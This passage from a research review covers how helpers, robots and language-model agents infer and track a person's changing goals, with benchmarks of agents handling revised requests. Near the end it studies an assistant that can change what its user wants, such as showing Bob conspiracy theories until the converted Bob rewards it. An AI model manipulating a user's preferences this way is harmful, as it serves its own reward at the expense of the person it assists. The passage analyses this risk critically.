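The network outputs the c_{t,k} in the responsibility formula. In each round, PRISM calculates the responsibilities, trains the network to predict them, and refits each reward function with the responsibilities as weights. For the labyrinth, it also penalises sharp changes in the network's output between steps. The network summarises only the record so far, so later steps don't affect its estimate of an earlier goal, unlike in the corridor.

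Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on the simulated agent that becomes more likely to give up with each collision. The agent tries to cross a five-by-five grid and returns to the start when it gives up. PRISM did not receive the number of collisions as input, but in the example they show, its estimated probability that the agent had given up rose sharply after several collisions. A memoryless model can't represent this dependence on past collisions.

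They also measured how far each method's recovered rewards led to wrong estimates of the value of each square. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Error for crossing the grid | Error for giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two goals | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL, two goals | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| PRISM's reward-fitting method, one goal | 2.06 | 6.74 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both goals, but their figures show that the one-goal method did better on crossing the grid. PRISM's clearest advantage is in recovering the second goal, which the one-goal method largely missed. PRISM's lead over HIQL is about the size of the variation between data splits.

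In the labyrinth, PRISM had a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. This score measures how much probability a model gives to actions in records it wasn't trained on. If the scores are natural logarithms averaged over actions, PRISM typically gave the mouse's next action a probability of about 52%, and SWIRL about 48%. With one goal, PRISM's score was −0.87, or about 42%.

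There are two reasons not to read much into PRISM's lead over SWIRL. Ke and colleagues had found that versions of SWIRL with longer memories predicted better than the one Sheng and colleagues used for comparison. The type of network also matters, because when Sheng and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, a model with three goals predicted no better than a model with one.

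A more serious concern is that PRISM's network receives the current action as well as the current location. Suppose a network infers that the woman is heading for the station whenever she steps right and for the café whenever she steps left. With β = 1, it would give every step a probability of 0.88, even if she were walking at random and nobody could predict her steps better than half the time. This is the problem of unlimited goal changes again. The penalty on sharp changes makes this problem less likely in the labyrinth, but Sheng and colleagues give no formula for the held-out score that would rule it out.

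The number of goals affects the score more than the choice between PRISM and SWIRL. PRISM's score in the labyrinth rises from −0.65 with three goals to −0.52 with six, which is a larger gain than its lead over SWIRL. Sheng and colleagues used three goals partly to compare PRISM directly with SWIRL, so the two methods' agreement on three isn't independent evidence that mice have three goals.

Sheng and colleagues also tried a version of PRISM with an explicit probability model for switches. It predicted about as well, but the rewards it recovered were harder to interpret.

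### Goals or stages of a task?

For their last test, Sheng and colleagues used BridgeData V2, a set of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. They sorted the camera images into 2,048 visual states and the movements into 32 actions. Without any labels, PRISM divided the recordings into four phases: moving the arm towards or away from an object, grasping, carrying, and making small adjustments. The boundaries were consistent across objects and settings.

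These phases would be useful to somebody teaching a robot, but they probably aren't changes of goal. A person who wants to put a cup on a shelf has to reach for it, grasp it and carry it, but their goal stays the same throughout. A method that finds a new reward function at each phase can't tell this person apart from one who grasped the cup, changed their mind and put it somewhere else. To tell the difference, an observer would have to know which sequences of phases belong to a single plan.

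Sheng and colleagues again had to choose the number of phases. Predictions kept improving up to six phases, the most they tried, but with five or more the segments became too short to name, so they reported four. They had also turned off the penalty on sharp changes for this test, so the network was freer to match the phase to each action.

### Tests on people

Nguyen and colleagues came closer to studying people's own changes of goal by using GPS records from 59 taxi trips in Singapore with the same origin and destination. They inferred two reward functions from the records. One strongly penalised being far from the destination, and the other rewarded driving on two particular roads, which they interpreted as an intention to take a detour. Drivers heading directly to the destination rarely changed their intention. Those on a detour tended to stay on it while traffic was slow and to switch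 to driving directly when they could go faster.

The model with switches predicted the routes better than one that gave each trip a single reward function. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed three reward functions, two of them were similar, which supports their choice of two. But they don't report checking with the drivers whether their goals had changed. A driver who left the motorway, crawled up a slip road and then sped up on a clear road may have planned the whole route from the start.

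In *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions*, Yang, Gao and Chi (2023) studied how clinicians treat sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which organs begin to fail. Their method divides each patient's record into stages and learns different treatment policies for them. The stages follow the patient's condition, so a clinician who treats severe shock differently from an early infection may have the same goal in both cases, the patient's recovery.

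Psychologists use similar hidden-state models for changes other than changes of goal. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) models people as alternating between an "engaged" strategy, in which they learn from rewards, and a "lapsed" one, in which they don't use what they have learned. *Spatio-Temporal Segmentation of Eye Movements During Complex Decision Making* tracks people's eye movements while they decide which way a drone should pass a set of obstacles, and divides those movements into phases. In *Revealing human sensitivity to a latent temporal structure of changes*, which of two options is better changes during the task, and participants have to notice.

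None of these studies compares inferred switches with independent evidence of when people changed their own goals. Researchers could ask people to press a button whenever they change their minds, but having to report switches might make people switch more or less often. Researchers could instead privately tell people when to head somewhere else, which would give exact times, but only for switches that somebody else had chosen.

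## Detecting a change of goal while helping someone

Researchers studying a recording of a mouse can use its later movements to work out what it wanted earlier. A helper has to act before seeing what the person does next. When the woman in the corridor takes three steps right and then one step left, a friend driving to meet her has to choose a direction straight away. Two more steps left would make it likely that she had changed her mind, but by then the friend may have driven the wrong way.

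### Turning too late or too soon

How long the friend should wait before turning depends on how often the woman slips and how often she changes her mind.

Suppose the friend turns only after she takes a certain number of steps in a row away from the friend's current destination. With β = 1, she slips on 12% of her steps. The table shows roughly how many steps she takes while the friend is driving the wrong way.

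| Steps in a row before turning | Wrong way because of slips, per 100 steps | Wrong way after each real change | Total per 100 steps, one change | Total per 100 steps, five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.1 | 13 | 18 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 28 |

If a person changes her mind once in 100 steps, a friend helping her does best to wait for three steps in a row that suggest a new goal before turning, or two if she changes it five times. A friend who turns after a single such step will turn the wrong way about ten times in 100 steps, so there is more reason to wait if each turn also takes time.

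In *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much a slow helper can reduce performance. Monkeys with brain implants steered a virtual robot to a target, while a controller guessed which target they wanted and adjusted their commands. When the target stayed still and an obstacle stood in the way, two monkeys succeeded in 71.5% of trials with help and 42.0% without it.

In another experiment, the target jumped to a new place when the robot was about halfway to it. The one monkey tested succeeded in 67.4% of trials with the controller's help and 79.7% without it. If the monkey turned late, the controller was often already confident about the old target and overrode the monkey's commands.

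### Filtering with a switch probability

The standard way to follow a changing goal is recursive Bayesian filtering, the method used earlier to follow the woman in the corridor. In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, Jain and Argall (2018) used it with a switch probability of 0.1 for a robot arm that people steer with a joystick. Their fullest version uses as evidence both how close the arm is to each object and how well the person's commands fit a movement towards it.

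The robot's share of the steering depends on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. Jain and Argall have the robot leave the steering to the person when the gap is below 0.3, because help towards the wrong goal can be worse than no help. Above 0.3, the robot's share grows with the gap, up to a maximum of 70% when the gap is above 0.9. In the corridor, the gap would be 0.96 after the third step right, 0.02 after the first step left and 0.76 after the second. A helper using this rule would push firmly towards the station, stop steering for one step, and then push towards the café.

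They tested the method on 12 people who had never used a robot arm. In one extra trial of each task, participants changed goals partway through, and a button press recorded when they did so. This gave the researchers an independent record of each switch, which the studies of recorded behaviour lacked, although the participants had been told to change goals.

After a person changed goals, a method that assumed one fixed goal often gave a high probability to the wrong object. The filter's estimates were significantly better in these trials. The filter took longer to start helping correctly when the goal changed than when it stayed the same, but people still finished the tasks faster with its help than without any.

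In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), the robot infers the goal from the operator's gaze and its own motion, and it can take over completely when it is certain. But once the robot is steering itself towards a cup, its motion reflects only its own earlier guess, so only the operator's gaze could reveal a change of mind. By contrast, Jain and Argall's 70% limit means the person's commands always have some effect.

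### Turning back without changing goals

The woman may turn back because she has left her rail card at home. A filter would soon infer that she had changed her mind, as it would when she walks the wrong way out of habit, though she had only made a mistake in planning the trip.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan only part of the way to their goal. In the model, a person considers a limited number of possible situations (38 on average in the main tests), picks a promising one and heads for it. They plan again when they get there or when something unexpected happens. Someone who plans like this may reach a locked door before realising they need another key.

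Sequential Inverse Plan Search starts with many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After every action, it gives more weight to guesses whose plans fit what the person did. It extends a plan only when the person has reached the end of it or departed from it, which greatly reduces computation. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the guesses that include it. The algorithm can also bring back goals it had discarded.

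In one test, an agent in a maze with locked doors could collect a yellow, red or blue gem. It took a key and opened a door, which made yellow look likely, then went back for a second key that it needed to reach the blue gem. The algorithm switched to blue when the agent turned back. A Boltzmann model kept giving yellow a high probability, because it treats undoing earlier steps as fairly likely noise. Over ten paths, the algorithm's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model.

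The algorithm assumes that the goal never changes, so it can make the opposite mistake of treating a change of goal as bad planning. An agent that wanted the yellow gem, opened the door and then decided on the blue one could make exactly the same moves as a bad planner that wanted the blue gem all along. The algorithm would infer bad planning in both cases. A helper should fetch the second key in either case, but a reminder about keys before the next trip would help only the bad planner.

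### Which past actions still matter?

A change of goal is harder to spot when different goals require many of the same actions. Someone who fetches yogurt could be making a smoothie or a parfait. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a robot to work out what a person is making as the two take turns in a kitchen.

The robot has a list of recipes and many possible sequences of actions for each. It keeps track of up to three subsets of the person's past actions and adds each new action to all of them. It infers that the person has changed goals only when none of the subsets fits any recipe.

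The robot then looks for earlier actions that could still be useful. It discards actions, starting with those used in the fewest recipes, until the rest and the latest action fit one recipe. Suppose someone fetches berries, switches on the blender, and then puts yogurt in a glass. If the robot discards the blender step, the remaining actions fit a fruit parfait.

The robot also chooses its own actions to make the person's next one informative. It prefers actions that would help with the most recipes that are still possible. Once either of them has done an action, neither can repeat it, so the person is left with actions that fewer recipes share. If both a smoothie and a parfait are possible, the robot can fetch the yogurt, leaving the person to choose between the blender and the oats.

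Ghose and colleagues tested this on simulated people using 30 recipes, which gave 870 ordered pairs of a first recipe and a different second one. Some of the simulated people kept to one recipe, some switched once at a random time, and some also made mistakes on 10% of their steps. When people switched, the robot identified the new recipe sooner than an adapted version of Jain and Argall's filter did, and the person and robot wasted fewer steps. But the filter didn't choose actions to reveal the person's goal, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from tracking subsets of past actions.

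They also tried the method once on a physical robot. One of the researchers, acting as the cook, began a berry smoothie, then put yogurt in the glass instead of the blender to make a fruit parfait. The robot quickly recognised the change and fetched oatmeal. The filter didn't detect the change until the final step.

The method detects a switch only when the person's actions contradict every recipe on the list, so it can miss a switch between overlapping recipes. Suppose a cook fetches tomatoes, oil and pasta for a pasta dish, then decides to make a green salad and fetches lettuce and cucumber. If pasta salad is also on the list, all five actions fit it, so the robot won't infer a switch and may put the pasta in the salad.

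A robot helping a cook does no harm by missing a change of recipe while the old and new recipes need the same things. If the cook switches from a smoothie to a parfait before anyone has fetched the yogurt, fetching it helps either way. The delay in noticing matters only once the robot does something that suits the old recipe alone, such as putting the yogurt in the blender.

A robot can mistake an error for a change of goal. If a cook making a smoothie picks up an onion by accident, there may be no recipe that includes both the onion and the cook's earlier actions, and the robot will wrongly infer that the cook has switched recipes.

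### Detecting a switch from movement alone

In *GUIDER 2.0*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise the movements that accompany a change of target. Their system is for people who remotely drive a robot and control its arm, for example when dismantling a nuclear site. The network estimates whether the operator has just changed target, using the last three seconds of motion and, for driving, a local map. It receives no information about the possible targets.

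A separate part of the system keeps a score for each target. When the network detects signs of a switch, the leading target's score can fall faster, and the scores of targets that fit the new movement can rise faster. A false alarm therefore redirects the system only if the movement also fits another target.

The training data came from 100,000 simulated journeys and 75,000 simulated arm movements. A simulator set the time and type of each switch, and a small language model chose the new target from a list. On test data produced the same way, the network detected 96.9% of driving switches and 99.11% of arm switches within half a second. It can therefore recognise the simulator's switches, but people may hesitate or drift before changing direction in ways the simulator didn't include.

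The network raised 1.57 false alarms a minute for driving and 0.15 for the arm. At the driving rate, an operator who changed destination once every ten minutes would set off about 16 false alarms for each real change.

Contreras and colleagues also ran the old and new versions of the system on 100 trials in which 20 people had controlled a simulated robot. In driving, the new version settled on the right destination half a second earlier on average. But nearly all of this gain came from a task in which nobody had to change destination, and the gain was not significant in the two tasks where people did. For the arm, the new version was about 0.7 seconds faster when people switched from one cube to another, but no faster when they switched from a can to a piece of fruit.

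On 20 recordings of a real robot arm, the new version settled on the right object earlier in 13 cases and at the same time in the other seven. The average gain was 1.73 seconds, but the median was only 0.14, so a few recordings account for most of it. The "switch" in these recordings was the moment when the operator finished looking at the scene and began reaching for an object. This may not have been a change of goal, since the operator may have planned to pick up that object from the start.

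None of these tests shows whether people would do better with the system's help, because the system made its predictions from recordings. *GUIDER* (2026), which evaluates an earlier version, deliberately separates inferring what the operator wants from deciding how the robot should intervene. Song and colleagues' study of monkeys shows why intervention needs its own test, since people may also behave differently once a robot starts to help.

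### Watching, probing and asking

A helper who only watches doesn't interrupt the person or influence what they do, but may have to wait a long time for an action that reveals their goal. *WoRD* (2026), a method for working out where someone is going, assumes this kind of observer. It also assumes that the person acts the same whether or not anyone is watching, which is less likely to be true when the observer is helping.

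Probing means acting so that the person's next move will reveal more about their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes a robot that looks for situations in which different goals call for different next actions. For example, when a cook could be making a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the last of the shared ingredients but leaves the cook to handle the kale, because whether it goes in the bowl or the pan will show which dish the cook is making. The robot balances how much it would learn from an action against how much the action would advance the task.

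Asking can be quicker than either. Suppose phoning the woman takes the friend one minute, and driving to the wrong place would waste ten. If the friend is 51% sure that the station is the right place, guessing would waste 4.9 minutes on average, so the call is worth making. At 98%, the call isn't worth making, because guessing would waste only 0.2 minutes on average.

A robot can't always ask whether someone has changed goals. Ghose and colleagues imagine a bricklayer who moves indoors to put up plasterboard when it starts to rain, and can't tell the robot because of the noise and ear protection. Even a clear answer can leave a lot out. Someone who asks for oatmeal hasn't said whether to make it with milk or water, and answering a robot's questions about every detail may take more effort than the robot saves.

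Probing can also change the goal the robot is trying to discover. Suppose a cook has no preference between a smoothie and a stew, and both would take the same number of steps. The robot fetches yogurt and a glass, which saves two steps on the smoothie. If each step has a reward of −1 and the cook is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the chance of a smoothie rises from 0.5 to 0.88. A robot that ignored its own influence would take the choice of a smoothie as evidence that the cook had wanted one all along.

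Ghose and colleagues' simulations couldn't reveal this problem, because the simulated people's recipes didn't depend on what the robot did. Song and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their controller, which assumes people don't adapt to its help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that even well-meant assistance can reduce people's autonomy, and say designers should make sure people consent to it.

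### When the new goal isn't on the list

All these methods choose from a limited set of possible goals. The set is a list of objects for Jain and Argall's robot, a list of recipes for Ghose and colleagues' robot, and a list of final goals for Sequential Inverse Plan Search. GUIDER 2.0 finds possible targets from its map and camera rather than being given a list, but it still chooses among the ones it has found.

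If the person's new goal isn't among those the helper considers, the helper can become confident about the wrong one. Suppose the woman turns round to visit a bookshop just beyond the café. A friend who considers only the station and the café will soon be almost certain that she is going to the café.

The helper could add "somewhere else" as a possible destination, with each step equally likely to go left or right, but this wouldn't help until she walked past the café door. That is because three steps left are more likely if she is going to the café (0.88³, or 0.68) than if she is going somewhere else (0.5³, or 0.13).

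The person may also decide to stop altogether. The rules of Ghose and colleagues' kitchen don't let either partner wait, so a cook who no longer wanted to make anything couldn't show it.

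## When the person says that the goal has changed

A short message can change an observer's belief about a person's goal as much as several steps can. Suppose the woman in the corridor has taken three steps towards the station and then texts her friend that she is going to the café. With σ = 0.1, the friend's belief that she is going to the station is 0.885 just before the text. If people report their goals correctly 99% of the time, the text lowers it to 0.07. Without the text, she would have to take three steps towards the café to lower it that far.

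The friend then only has to turn the car. A language-model agent (a language model that can use tools such as a web browser) must first work out the current goal from a conversation that still contains the old one. It must then act on the current goal without relying on anything left over from the old one, and it can fail at this even after identifying the current goal correctly.

### Naming the goal and acting on it

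*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turns existing test questions into conversations in which the user's request develops. The user may reveal a new detail, revise an old one (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task (booking the restaurant instead of finding it). Each conversation ends with the original question, so its answer key still applies. The user switches tasks only after completing the earlier one, so these aren't quite goal switches.

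The nine models tested included GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT 5.5 solved 99% of school maths problems when it received each whole problem at once, but 80.5% after two changes of each kind.

In one test, GPT 5.1 had to state the current goal after every turn. It was right 98% of the time with one revision to a detail of the task, and 96% with two. It lost track more often when the task itself changed, and was right 89% of the time with one switch and 82% with two.

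They also told GPT 5.5 the user's true current request at every turn, this time with questions about databases. In conversations with task switches, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when it received the whole question at once. The remaining gap is only five answers out of 100, but some gap remained in every type of conversation they tried.

### Requirements that no longer apply

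*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a test that measures the harm done by outdated requirements. Each request is a set of requirements, and the user can add, delete or replace one at a time. Someone might ask for a Java program that sorts its output, then ask for Python instead, then say that sorting isn't necessary. The researchers include a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade. At the end, a simulated user asks for the final answer without repeating which requirements still apply.

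The main test has 125 tasks, including programming, arithmetic, database queries and summaries. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model earned full credit.

| Model | Whole task at once | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
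| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| HY3 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

More changes also make a conversation longer, which could lower scores on its own. To check this, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B every final requirement in the first message, then added messages saying that nothing had changed. Its average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.778 when it answered after a single message, 0.734 with the added messages, and 0.469 in conversations of the same length with revisions. Length therefore explains only a small part of the overall loss.

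Arithmetic was an exception. The score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 in the long conversations, whether or not they contained revisions, because the model tended to commit to an answer too early. Tack and colleagues took their maths problems from the same collection, so conversation length may also explain some of the fall they measured.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with StateForge, a system that keeps a list of the requirements that still apply and adds it to the conversation before the agent answers. They compared it with other approaches in separate runs, again using Qwen3.5-122B.

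| What the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation, with a running summary | 0.354 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the true final requirements | 0.549 |
| The final task in a single message | 0.778 |

Giving the agent the true requirements closed less than half of the gap between 0.367 and 0.778, so better tracking alone wouldn't have been enough. Outdated requirements may not have caused all of the remaining loss, since the agent also had a longer conversation to deal with.

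The list itself may not have caused the improvement. In a rerun, StateForge scored 0.428, while a simple recap using the same amount of computation scored 0.441, a difference well within what chance could produce.

Knowing the current requirements may not be enough, partly because an old requirement can still affect decisions that were based on it. Suppose an agent picks a restaurant because one guest is vegetarian, and then that guest drops out. The agent may remove "vegetarian" from its list but keep the restaurant. StateForge is designed to remove such conclusions too. Agents also made mistakes with the new information. In tasks that required calling a software tool, they often put the new value in the wrong place, which is like entering a traveller's new destination as the departure city.

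A user can help by repeating the whole request at the end. In simulated delivery and travel tasks, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.697 when the request stayed the same, 0.594 when it changed, and 0.720 when the user restated the final request. Restating it improved only partial credit, since the agent fully completed 19% of tasks in all three conditions.

### Interrupting an agent at work

An agent partway through a task may also have to change what it has already done. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents InterruptBench, in which agents carry out 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. By default, the user interrupts about 60% of the way through the agent's original course of action. The interruption adds a missing detail, revises a mistaken one or retracts an unnecessary one. The table gives success rates calculated from the paper's counts of completed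 tasks.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

The type of interruption made little difference to these rates, but it greatly affected how well an agent did without the update. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2% of the revision tasks without the correction, and on 30% of the retraction tasks without being told that a requirement no longer applied. The extra requirement often seems to have made no difference to the answer.

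Zou and colleagues compare interrupted agents with agents that never received the update, not with agents that had the full request from the start. Their results therefore show that the updates helped, but not how many failures the interruptions caused, since some of these web tasks may have been too hard even without an interruption.

One failure clearly came from the interruption. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey should start at Randyland, a landmark in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong journey. The agent needed to edit the form and calculate the route again, not just acknowledge the message.

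*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly agents adapt when simulated bank, airline and shop customers change goals. It counts the turns from the change until the agent acknowledges the new goal, until it first uses a relevant tool, and until it achieves the goal. If the customer changes goals at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the three recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

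They tested older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o recovered from 92% of goal changes in new airline tasks and 88% in new retail tasks. But an agent counts as having recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if it never achieves the goal.

In the retail tasks, 89% of GPT-4o's tool calls also counted as redundant, compared with 14% in the airline tasks. A call counts as redundant if it exactly repeats a recent one, or if the agent calls the same function more than twice in a batch, so looking up three different orders could count. These rates combine conversations with and without a change of goal, so they can't show whether the changes caused the redundant calls.

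### Undoing work for the old goal

An agent may understand a new goal perfectly and still be unable to achieve it because of something it has already done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide actions into four kinds according to how far an agent can take them back:

- reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo;
- creating a file is *reversible*, because the agent can delete it;
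- sending an email is *compensable*, because the agent can't unsend it but can send a correction;
- settling a payment may be *irreversible*.

When the user revises a request, one method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. The agent keeps its work up to that point, undoes or compensates for what it did afterwards, and makes a new plan. In one run, the user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. The agent kept eight completed steps and had to compensate for only one.

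They compared this method with four alternatives, using simulated tools and mainly the model DeepSeek-V3. Another model scored the quality of the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the revision | Quality | Completed steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Know the revised request from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.4 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 |
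| Carry on, with the revision added to the request | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict worked about as well as starting again and preserved much more work. It didn't save computing, because the agent processed about 17% more text than when it started again. The method also doesn't look for conflicts among reversible actions, so if the agent had put the indoor dinner in a calendar before emailing anyone, the entry could remain.

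### Robots that continue the old movement

A robot can receive a new instruction in plain words and still carry out the old one. *DERAIL* (2026) examines robot-control models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers changed the instruction partway through a movement, for example from picking up a red block to picking up a blue one. They discarded any movements the model had already planned, so leftover commands couldn't cause a failure.

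Later changes to the instruction were harder to follow. In one set of simulated tasks, the model π0.5 succeeded 90% of the time when the instruction changed after 10 steps, but only 34% of the time when it changed after 25. Even a model trained on the instruction "remain still" often kept reaching for a nearby object when it received that instruction mid-movement.

This probably happens because, in the training demonstrations, a gripper close to an object almost always goes on to grasp it. The camera image can therefore outweigh the instruction. In π0.5, differences between instructions were clear in the part that processes language but much weaker in the part that produces movements.

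The researchers' correction compares the movement a_new that the model produces under the new instruction with the movement a_old it would produce under another one, such as the old instruction. It then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_new + w(a_new − a_old)

Suppose the new instruction still moves the gripper 2 cm towards the red block, and the old one would move it 3 cm. With w = 0.6, the correction reduces the movement to 2 + 0.6 × (2 − 3) = 1.4 cm. The full method compares the new instruction with every other task whose demonstrations pass close to the gripper's current position, and gives the closest ones the most weight.

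With this correction, π0.5's success rate rose from 5.8% to 54.6% in another set of simulated tasks. On a real robot arm, a related model succeeded in 52 of 80 trials with the correction and 22 of 80 without it. The full method needs demonstrations of every task that might interfere, which would be harder to provide in a home than in a laboratory.

### What simulated users leave out

In all the tests of language-model agents above, the user's messages come from a script or another language model. Simulated users like these can make an agent look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who tended to be more cooperative and give more information at the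 start. The people were playing customers with goals the researchers had assigned, so the study doesn't show how people behave when they change their own minds.

An agent's success rate can also vary with the model that plays the user, by up to 9 percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). Researchers may not notice a bad simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), four sets of checks all failed to detect a simulated user that gave one agent overly favourable feedback, even though the feedback changed the agents' rankings.

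Real people may also change goals without saying so. Someone planning a trip to a conference might lose interest in the conference and start asking about beaches, without mentioning that the trip is now a holiday. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers often signal a change explicitly, and leave unannounced changes to future work.

People can also misreport their goals. The woman might not want to admit that she would rather have lunch than see her sister, so she might tell her friend that she is still going to the station. If people reported their goals correctly only 80% of the time, her text about the café would lower the friend's probability that she is going to the station from 0.885 to 0.66, rather than to 0.07.

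Even an honest message can leave unclear whether a new request replaces the old one or adds to it. Suppose the woman asks an agent to book a table at the café. She may have given up on the trip, or she may want lunch before her train. IntentFlux largely avoids this problem because the researchers decide in advance whether each message adds, deletes or replaces a requirement. In a check of 100 messages, 96 expressed the intended change faithfully. The woman's message has no such label, and an agent that guesses wrongly might cancel a train ticket she still needs. The agent can book the table immediately, since that is right either way, but it should ask her before cancelling the ticket.

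## Which of a person's changing goals should count

Even a helper who knows when a person's goal changed has to decide whether to serve the earlier goal, the later one, or whichever the person would endorse on reflection. The answer may depend on why the goal changed, since someone who has given in to temptation may want different help from someone who has changed their mind.

### A lapse or a change of mind

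*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. It explains the detour with hyperbolic discounting, which also explained why Alice kept putting off her paper.

Suppose a man gives a meal at the café a value of 10 and a doughnut a value of 6, and divides the value of any reward d steps away by 1 + d. The doughnut shop is six steps away, and the café is two steps beyond it. At the start, the meal is worth 10/9, or 1.11, and the doughnut 6/7, or 0.86, so he heads for the café. One step from the shop door, the meal is worth 10/4, or 2.5, and the doughnut 6/2, or 3. He goes in, although he still values the meal at 10 and the doughnut at 6.

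A *naive* person doesn't foresee this, but a *sophisticated* person knows that if his route passes the shop, he will eat a doughnut, which is worth 0.86 at the start. If a longer route avoids the shop and reaches the café in ten steps, the meal there is worth 10/11, or 0.91, so he takes that route. If the detour takes 12 steps, the meal is worth only 0.77, so he sets out for a doughnut straight away.

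| Explanation | Route on this trip | Similar trips later |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Heads for the café, but goes into the shop when he gets close | The same again |
| Sophisticated | Takes the long way round, or goes straight for a doughnut | The same again |
| Change of mind | May turn towards the nearest doughnut shop at any point | Depends on what he wants that day |

A single trip may not be enough to tell a naive person from one who changed his mind just outside the shop, but several trips can help. In one test, Evans and colleagues used three trips by the same person, who ate doughnuts on two of them and took a long detour to the café on the third. Their method gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because avoiding temptation explained the detour better than random error did. A model without time-inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts.

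Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so this could be an even split, but it suggests that many people don't simply count choices. In another experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the person liked the café and knew about all the restaurants. They rated temptation as the best explanation for both the lapse and the detour. Other participants, who didn't see that evidence, more often suggested that the person had a false belief, such as not knowing a nearer branch of the doughnut shop was open, or that they liked one particular branch.

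Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values, 10 and 6, as the man's real preferences. A helper who agreed would steer him past the shop, but one who trusted his judgement at the door would let him in. His behaviour doesn't show which helper is right. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) also defines a *resolute* person, who keeps to the preferences they had at the start and so would walk past the doughnuts. With the ordinary discount factor γ, earlier and later preferences don't conflict in this way, and resolute, naive and sophisticated people all act optimally.

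Copying the plans of a sophisticated person, one who foresees their own lapses, doesn't settle which goals should count either. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) shows that sophisticated people never abandon a project halfway, but in some tasks they collect only a tiny fraction of the available reward. They may turn down projects worth starting because they foresee every lapse. Naive people, who don't foresee their lapses, always collect at least 1/b of the reward, where b measures how strongly they overweight the present.

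### When the helper can change what the person wants

The man's temptation didn't depend on his helper, but an assistant can also influence what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues represent this with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. It has the usual states and actions, plus a set Θ of cognitive states, each with its own reward function R_θ. The transition function becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

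so an action can change the person's reward function as well as their situation.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original views. These are his rewards at each step:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
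| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, the better plan depends on which Bob evaluates it:

| Evaluated by | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Converted Bob | −300 | 300 |
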